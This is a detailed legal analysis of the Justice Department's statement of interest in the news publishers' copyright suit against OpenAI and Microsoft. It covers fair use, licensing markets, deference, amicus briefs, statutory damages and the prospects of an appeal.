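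The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS gives publishers some indirect help. ROSS lost even though its users never saw the text it had copied, which counts against the department's view that harm has to come from text the public can see. But the ruling does not establish dilution, because one company trying to replace one service is very different from a large number of new works entering the market.

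A suit by music publishers against Anthropic over song lyrics may produce a clearer answer. The publishers say that Anthropic's model, Claude, can write competing lyrics, and Judge Eumi Lee heard argument about this in San Jose on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She appeared open to the defence that training was fair use, and thought even "mash-up" lyrics might be (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her ruling is hard to predict from either hearing.

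### Lost licence fees

The publishers could also claim harm from losing the fees that OpenAI would have paid for permission to train on their articles. The department does not discuss this kind of harm in its section on the fourth factor, even though recent rulings on it favour OpenAI.

The argument that lost licensing fees count as market harm is circular. A critic who quotes a novel under fair use could always have paid the novelist instead, so if lost fees counted as harm, every fair use would harm the copyright owner. Judge Chhabria rejected the argument for this reason. Judge Alsup also rejected it, as the law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule* explains.

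The rule is less one-sided in New York. In *Texaco*, the 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, the appeals court counted lost licensing fees, partly because publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying rights. In 2006 the same court refused to count them for a book that reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters, because the use was transformative. Stein will probably follow the later case if he finds training highly transformative. Otherwise, evidence that AI companies already buy licences could matter a great deal.

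### The policy claims and their evidence

The department opens its statement with several claims about what would happen if Stein ruled for the publishers. The table lists the support the department gives for each claim.

| Claim | Support in the statement |
|---|---|
| AI is important to national security | A 2022 web page by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, and a 2026 executive order |
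| AI helps scientific research | Web pages by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| AI helps independent writers compete | One writer's work on data centres and an article that relied on it |
| Only the largest technology companies might be able to pay licence fees | None |
| Fees would disproportionately benefit "legacy media outlets" | The volume of text they have published, without figures |
| Licensing would give foreign AI companies an advantage | None |

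The department gives sources mainly for claims few people dispute. It cites none for its claims about what licensing would cost or who could afford it, which matter most to its case against a licence requirement.

In footnote 13 of its statement, the Justice Department "takes no position" on whether licensing would be "financially or logistically feasible". It still maintains that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage. In the same footnote, it acknowledges that publishers have already signed licensing agreements with developers.

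In *Ziff Davis CEO*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Shah (2026) asks what the difficulty is if companies are already signing these agreements. Vivek Shah runs Ziff Davis, one of the plaintiffs, so he has an interest in the answer. According to Fischer and Flynn, his point is that the government's argument is muddled.

The department can object to the expense of licensing without deciding whether a licensing system would work, so the footnote does not quite contradict its argument. But if the department doesn't know whether licensing is affordable, it has little basis for warning that licensing would leave only the largest companies in the market. It says only that this "might" happen, and calls the result an "oligopoly".

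### Whether fees would shut out small companies

Shah mainly complains that the department did not try to estimate licence fees or compare them with developers' other costs. He writes that OpenAI has told investors it expects to spend $750 billion on computing by 2030, while royalties and licensing payments in the whole US music industry come to less than $20 billion a year. He argues that a similar sum for news publishers would be a "rounding error" for AI companies.

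That is an exaggeration. If OpenAI's $750 billion covers about five years, it averages $150 billion a year, and $20 billion would be 13% of that. But several developers would share the cost, and there is no particular reason to think news would earn as much as music. Shah argues more convincingly that the need for computing power already keeps small companies from training the most advanced models, and that startups generally build on other companies' models instead.

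Reported deals give a better idea of prices. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its parent company, News Corp, had signed an agreement with OpenAI that could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year under a licence that also covers training. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such agreements, added one in June between OpenAI and the Brazilian newspaper Folha that settled Folha's lawsuit.

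These sums are tiny for OpenAI but would be a serious burden for a startup that had raised $100 million, especially if it needed ten such licences. The department's concern about competition is therefore plausible for smaller developers. But the department does not consider a system that charges each developer a share of its revenue, which would cost a startup very little until it had customers.

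Its complaint about "legacy media" is weaker. Large newspapers would earn more in total because they have published more, but paying in proportion to the text used does not unfairly favour them. The plaintiffs also include The Intercept and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, which hardly fit the description "old mainstream media companies". Shah notes that ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for songwriters, pay individual creators as well as large companies. Werdmuller raises the separate question of whether publishers share their gains fairly with the people who write for them.

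### Whether licences could cover enough text

Existing deals do not prove that developers could license everything they use. The department points out that a company might pay for live news, paywalled articles or other special access even if training on text it already has is free. A company may also sign a deal to end a lawsuit. The Times's agreement with Amazon is better evidence of a market for training rights because it expressly covers training.

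Sag thinks the department should have emphasized the problem of scale much more. Collective licensing can work for millions of rights, as ASCAP shows, but he argues that it "simply won't scale into the billions". Developers need trillions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, and well-publicized licensing deals cover a tiny fraction of them. He expects a market for some valuable, concentrated collections, such as Reddit's, but not for the rest.

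A rough calculation supports him. If the publishers' 10.8 million works average 1,000 tokens each, they total about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of a training set of ten trillion tokens. A developer that licensed all of them would still have almost all of its text to deal with, including old blogs and forum posts whose authors nobody can find.

Shah could use the same calculation. If news articles are such a small part of the text, a developer that thinks the price is too high can leave them out, and if doing so would make the model noticeably worse, the articles are worth paying for. Chhabria made much the same argument about books. He found it hard to believe that no licensing market would develop if companies had to either buy licences or do without the books, though he noted that Meta had tried to license books and found the logistics too difficult.

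Sag's argument is therefore strongest against a rule that every author must give permission, and weaker as a reason not to pay large publishers, who are easy to find and willing to license their work. But Stein would find it hard to treat the two groups differently, because if training on a newspaper article without permission is unlawful, training on a stranger's blog post may well be too. Congress could create a collective system with different rules for different kinds of text, but a judge deciding a lawsuit cannot.

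### Foreign rivals and national security

The department warns that legal rules that make it "significantly more difficult" to build an American AI industry would threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. This is a general claim about burdensome rules, though Shah quotes it as if it were directly about licensing. The department never shows that a licence requirement would be that burdensome.

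The Government Accountability Office's warning does not show that licensing would harm national security, because it concerns failure to adopt AI and integrate it effectively. An intelligence agency can use an AI system whether or not its developer paid for the training text. Fees could matter if they slowed American developers so much that the agency had only worse systems to choose from, but that depends on costs that the Justice Department did not estimate.

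Companies in some other countries would probably train on American articles without paying. Shah accepts this, but asks whether the United States should give up its respect for intellectual property because its adversaries have. Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade group Digital Content Next, similarly objected that copyright law "does not make technological ambition a defense" for copying that harms creators (Kint, 2026). The department's argument would also apply to almost any law that costs American AI companies money, including tax law, so the department needs to explain why copyright in particular should give way.

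Chhabria had already called the claim that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology "ridiculous". A company that loses on fair use will often be able to pay for a licence and carry on. The department does not go as far as Meta did. It leaves open whether paid licensing would be an "existential threat" to the industry and claims only a competitive disadvantage. That claim is easier to defend but is a weaker reason to excuse the copying.

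Sag agrees with the department on dilution, but would be surprised if a court cited national security or competition as a reason for its reading of fair use law. He thinks such concerns could still influence judges "below the surface". Chhabria suggested a way to consider security more openly, writing that training a model for a nonprofit purpose such as national security might be fair use even if it caused some market dilution. Under that approach, a judge could protect a nonprofit model built for national security and still require OpenAI to pay for the articles used to train ChatGPT.

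## How much the statement can affect the case

Judge Stein does not have to follow the statement or even mention it when he rules. Its influence depends on whether he finds its arguments convincing. OpenAI and Microsoft already make most of those arguments themselves, with evidence that the department does not discuss. The House Democrats' letter will probably matter even less in court, though the issues they raise in it could matter on appeal.

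### Legal weight and persuasive weight

Stein has to apply the Copyright Act as the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York have interpreted it. He must follow *Authors Guild v. Google* on any point it settles. The statement may persuade him but does not bind him. The same is true of the California rulings on AI training, the Third Circuit's decision against ROSS and the Copyright Office's report. According to Axios, the Times has argued against OpenAI that binding precedents should decide the case, not the recent California rulings.

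Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) described the filing as having "advisory rather than legal weight". Fischer adds that statements of interest can still carry significant weight and help persuade judges. Both descriptions are right, but the department's strongest passages quote *Authors Guild*, which binds Stein regardless of who quotes it.

### Loper Bright and the department's own view

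The department cites *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, to argue that the Register's view of market dilution deserves no deference. In that case, a federal agency could require fishing boats to carry observers, but the law did not clearly say whether it could make some herring boat owners pay for them. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered, even if they would have read the law differently. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency just because the statute is unclear.

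An agency's view can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 case that *Loper Bright* left in place, the weight of that view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. The appeals court in New York took this approach to the Copyright Office even before *Loper Bright*. In a 2016 case about music on the video site Vimeo, the court considered the office's opinion on older recordings, found it unconvincing and ruled the other way.

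By the same reasoning, Stein owes the department no deference. The department would have had a weak claim to deference even under *Chevron*, because it doesn't administer the fair use rule and because the Supreme Court had long refused to defer to positions that agencies adopted only for a lawsuit. The department doesn't ask for deference, so it isn't contradicting itself. But without deference, Stein has to compare the reasoning in two government documents that disagree.

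The Copyright Office's 107-page report is more thorough than the Justice Department's 20-page statement. The department has also changed sides on fair use since its Supreme Court briefs of 2020 and 2022, although those cases involved different kinds of copying. The department has the better argument about dilution, at least for news, while the office has the better argument about whether outputs are relevant to training.

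The lawmakers' complaint has some legal relevance. If the department did not consult the government's copyright specialists, its view looks less thorough, and a judge could reasonably give it less weight.

### How the statement might persuade

A judge may be more willing to rule for OpenAI if the government has said that doing so would serve the public. But the Third Circuit, in the ROSS case, is the only court known to have ruled on AI training after receiving the statement, and it was not persuaded. That is weak evidence of how Stein will rule, because ROSS's search engine was very different from ChatGPT and the statement arrived late in that appeal.

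On the last page of its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice also limits its own influence by conceding that fair use "hinges on the specific facts and uses at issue in each case". It also warns there against broad liability that would make training generally unlawful without a licence. Stein could rule against OpenAI on the evidence about its particular models and products, and say that he had followed the department's point about specific facts.

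### The summary judgment motions

OpenAI, Microsoft and the five news organisations all asked for summary judgment on 4 September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. OpenAI filed separate briefs for the news cases (*Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026) and the book cases (OpenAI, 2026), and requested oral argument in both. Microsoft argued that training the model behind Copilot, its AI assistant, is fair use (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The book authors also asked for a partial ruling (the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law*, 2026).

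When both sides ask for summary judgment, the judge considers each request separately and gives the side opposing it the benefit of any real factual dispute. Stein could therefore refuse all the motions and send the case to trial. Under *Google v. Oracle*, a jury may have to settle disputed facts, such as how many readers a newspaper lost, but the judge decides the legal question of whether those facts make the use fair. The statement is not evidence, so it can help OpenAI only with the legal question.

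Much of the evidence is hidden from the public. PPC Land reports that traffic figures and revenue comparisons are redacted in the September filings. Those figures bear directly on the fourth fair use factor, and the department filed its statement before the parties presented them.

The news publishers' motion covers only training, the same stage that the department addressed. In their 76-page reply to the companies' motions on 23 October, they also attacked retrieval, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages to help it answer a question. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their main arguments:

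- Copying articles for training and for retrieval serves the same purpose as the originals, which is to deliver news to readers.
- The companies had no good justification for copying the articles, because their own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise, meaning to handle text they had not seen before.
- The companies, not the publishers, have to prove whether the copying harmed the market.
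- The publishers never gave permission. They objected through their terms of use, by blocking the companies' automated collection programs and by suing.

The admission about news content could help the publishers, since the Third Circuit asked whether ROSS had needed what it copied. It could also hurt them, because if the models work almost as well without news, the articles are worth less to OpenAI, which weakens any claim that it owes a lot for them.

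OpenAI filed its own 37-page opposition the same day. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse training with web browsing, which lets ChatGPT discuss current events. This is a good answer to part of the publishers' claim about lost readers, but it shifts attention to browsing, which the department does not defend. OpenAI also says it used data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, applied a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites, and did not bypass paywalls.

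*Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) says the last briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a hearing or ruling.

### The withdrawn study

The plaintiffs lost one piece of evidence before Stein could weigh it, a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing books by people. On 23 September OpenAI asked Stein to strike the study, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. He granted the motion on 6 October, and according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

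Albanese reports that the study's author denies having a conflict and that the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. OpenAI's account omits both details. The order is therefore weak evidence that the study was wrong. The study matters mainly to the book authors, because the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* lacked this kind of evidence of market dilution. It matters less to the newspapers, which have their own figures on readers and revenue.

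### How the plaintiffs answered the statement

The news publishers objected to what the department wrote when they asked Stein to give the statement no weight. They also had time to question how the department prepared it, since they filed their response nine days after the Axios story about the surprised copyright agencies. PayAuthors' account mentions no such complaint, and no party appears to have publicly asked Stein to investigate whether a company helped prepare the statement. The publishers had good reason not to raise the issue, because they had no proof and a judge would probably rather hear why the government was wrong about fair use.

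### The outside briefs

Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs by the 30 October deadline. Of these, 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight were neutral. By that count, the plaintiffs had the support of half of the briefs, or 59% of those that took a side, although Harfield calls their share a majority.

The number of briefs on each side matters little because judges don't decide cases by counting them, and organisations with money at stake are more likely to file. The briefs are more useful for showing who disagrees with the department and on which points.

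Supporters of the plaintiffs include trade groups for publishers and record companies, the Writers Guilds, PEN America, the filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, according to Hendrix. A group of book and journal publishers argues that fair use should not replace licensing where licences are practical. The Copyright Alliance tells Stein that robust markets for training licences already exist, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. The department left the questions of licensing and pirated copies open.

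The companies' supporters include library associations, the EFF, Authors Alliance, several technology trade groups, the AI companies Midjourney and Runway, and the investment firm Khosla Ventures. The Chamber of Progress, which had asked the White House for government intervention in 2025, filed its own brief supporting them.

Some briefs, like the Wikimedia Foundation's, do not clearly support either side. The Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, filed a joint brief with the Human Consent Foundation. The agency said it advocated no outcome, but Hendrix notes that its argument that licences are workable favours the plaintiffs.

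Hendrix also lists Matthew Sag's brief as supporting neither party. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) calls the training highly transformative and rejects most of the harms the plaintiffs claim, both of which favor OpenAI. But he again disagrees with the department about whether outputs matter when judging training. Unlike the department, he also accepts that some indirect substitution might count as market harm in the right case.

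On 30 October OpenAI published a post with extracts from 20 filings that support fair use. According to Rijo, the list includes Sag's brief and ends with the government's statement. OpenAI did not mention any brief for the news plaintiffs, include Wikimedia's brief or give the total number filed. A company can choose its own quotations, but someone who read only the post could easily think nearly everyone agreed with OpenAI. The statement is also useful outside court, because OpenAI can now tell the public, investors and other publishers that the US government is on its side. That might help it in settlement talks even if Stein ignores the statement.

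### What OpenAI and Microsoft could owe

A copyright owner who wins can usually choose either compensation based on its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Under 17 U.S.C. § 504(c), statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work. They can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning roughly that the infringer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the risk.

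The table applies those amounts to the 10.8 million works in the news publishers' claims. The last column assumes, for illustration, that every 100 articles, on average, count as one work.

| Damages per work | 10.8 million works | 108,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the normal minimum | $8.1 billion | $81 million |
| $30,000, the normal maximum | $324 billion | $3.24 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $1.62 trillion | $16.2 billion |

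The larger figures are not realistic forecasts. Even at $3,000 a work, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay for each pirated book, the total would be $32.4 billion, and a short news item is worth much less than a book. These totals also leave out the book authors' claims.

The last column relies on the rule that all the parts of a compilation count as one work. In 2010 the appeals court in New York applied it to music albums, allowing one award per album rather than per song. If a newspaper issue is treated like an album, the publishers' total would be much smaller. But in 2016 the same court allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had also released individually. Newspapers publish articles individually on their websites, so the publishers have a good argument for separate awards for recent articles, but a weaker one for old articles that first appeared only in print. The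 publishers argue for damages per article, and OpenAI disputes this.

Registration could reduce the total further. An owner generally cannot get statutory damages for a published work unless it registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the articles. For example, a newspaper might not own a freelancer's article, or might have registered an article too late. It could still seek its actual losses for an article it registered late, but it would have to prove them.

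The publishers also can't multiply the award by the number of times OpenAI copied an article. If OpenAI used the same flood report to train five models, it would normally owe one award for that report.

A ruling that training is fair use and only some outputs infringe would reduce damages the most. The publishers could then collect only for the articles those outputs copied. For 1,000 articles, the maximum would be $150 million, even if every infringement was wilful. The department's attempt to separate training from outputs is therefore worth a lot to OpenAI.

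The statement might also help OpenAI if the court rules that training was not fair use. A company that reasonably believed its copying was fair use has a good defence against a finding of wilfulness, and OpenAI could point out that the government reached the same conclusion. The publishers would answer that the department wrote the statement years after much of the copying, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI believed at the time, though it would still be some evidence that the belief was reasonable.

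### Whether the letter can change anything in court

The letter asks the department for information and asks nothing of Stein. A party could send him a copy, but he would have little reason to consider lawmakers' suspicions, which are not evidence about fair use. Members of Congress who want to influence the ruling can file an amicus brief. Hendrix lists Jamie Raskin and Jerrold Nadler, both senior House Democrats, among those who did.

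Proof that OpenAI helped write the statement would matter more. Stein could then treat the statement as an extra brief from OpenAI and give its claims about the public interest little weight. That would embarrass the company and the department but probably not change the result. The precedents would be the same, and nobody is asking Stein to rule for OpenAI merely because the government supports it.

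The rules on amicus briefs do little to reveal whether a party helped the government with a brief. In the federal appeals courts, an outside group generally has to disclose whether a party's lawyers wrote any of its brief or whether a party paid for it, but the federal government is exempt. The exemption makes sense if judges can assume that the government is presenting its own views, which the lawmakers question.

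Stein could ask the companies' lawyers at oral argument whether they or their clients had contributed to the statement. Lawyers are not allowed to knowingly make false statements to a judge, so a simple question might get a more useful answer than months of letters. He may well decide it isn't worth the time. The publishers could also seek a court order for the companies' messages to the department, but Stein would probably refuse to delay a nearly finished round of motions for documents with so little bearing on fair use.

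Timing is also a problem for the lawmakers, because a fight over the department's internal papers could take years and Axios expected a ruling within months of the September motions.

### Withdrawing or amending the statement

The department could withdraw the statement by telling Stein that it no longer holds the view. Government lawyers occasionally do this, usually after an election. In February 2021, under President Biden, the department wrote to the Supreme Court that it no longer considered the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, invalid. The case had already been argued, and the justices later dismissed it because the plaintiffs had no right to sue.

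The Justice Department is very unlikely to withdraw the statement while Trump is president, since it matches his administration's stated policy. A withdrawal would also have a limited effect, because Judge Stein has presumably read the arguments already and OpenAI could repeat any he found persuasive.

The department could more plausibly file a supplement. It has good reason to, because the Third Circuit has since ruled against ROSS and the statement quotes only part of the White House's sentence on AI training and copyright. It could also consult the two copyright agencies first and tell Stein whether they agreed. That would answer much of the lawmakers' complaint without anyone handing over a draft. But a supplement filed after oral argument might annoy Stein, and he could refuse to consider it.

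### The government's role in an appeal

Whoever loses will probably appeal, but a party normally has to wait until the trial court has finished its whole case. If Stein rules only on training, he can allow an early appeal on an important and disputed legal question, as Judge Bibas did in the ROSS case. The statement could help show that the question is important, but the disagreement between the judges in California is better evidence that it is disputed.

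The appeals court would decide the legal questions without deferring to Stein, even if he had relied heavily on the statement. Its decision would bind every federal trial judge in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so the government would have more to gain from persuading the appeals court than from persuading Stein.

On appeal, the government can file an amicus brief without anyone's permission, and the court can also invite one. Because the Solicitor General's consultation rules cover appeals, the Copyright Office would have a better chance to object than it apparently had in August 2026. The lawmakers' questions could be more useful then, because any answers might affect how the government writes its next brief and how the judges read it.

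The government's position could also change before the case ends. The Third Circuit took about 19 months to decide the ROSS appeal after Bibas's ruling. If Stein rules in early 2027 and an appeal takes as long, the appeals court would decide in the second half of 2028. The Supreme Court would probably not hear the case until after Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next administration could be the one to present the government's position on AI training to the justices.
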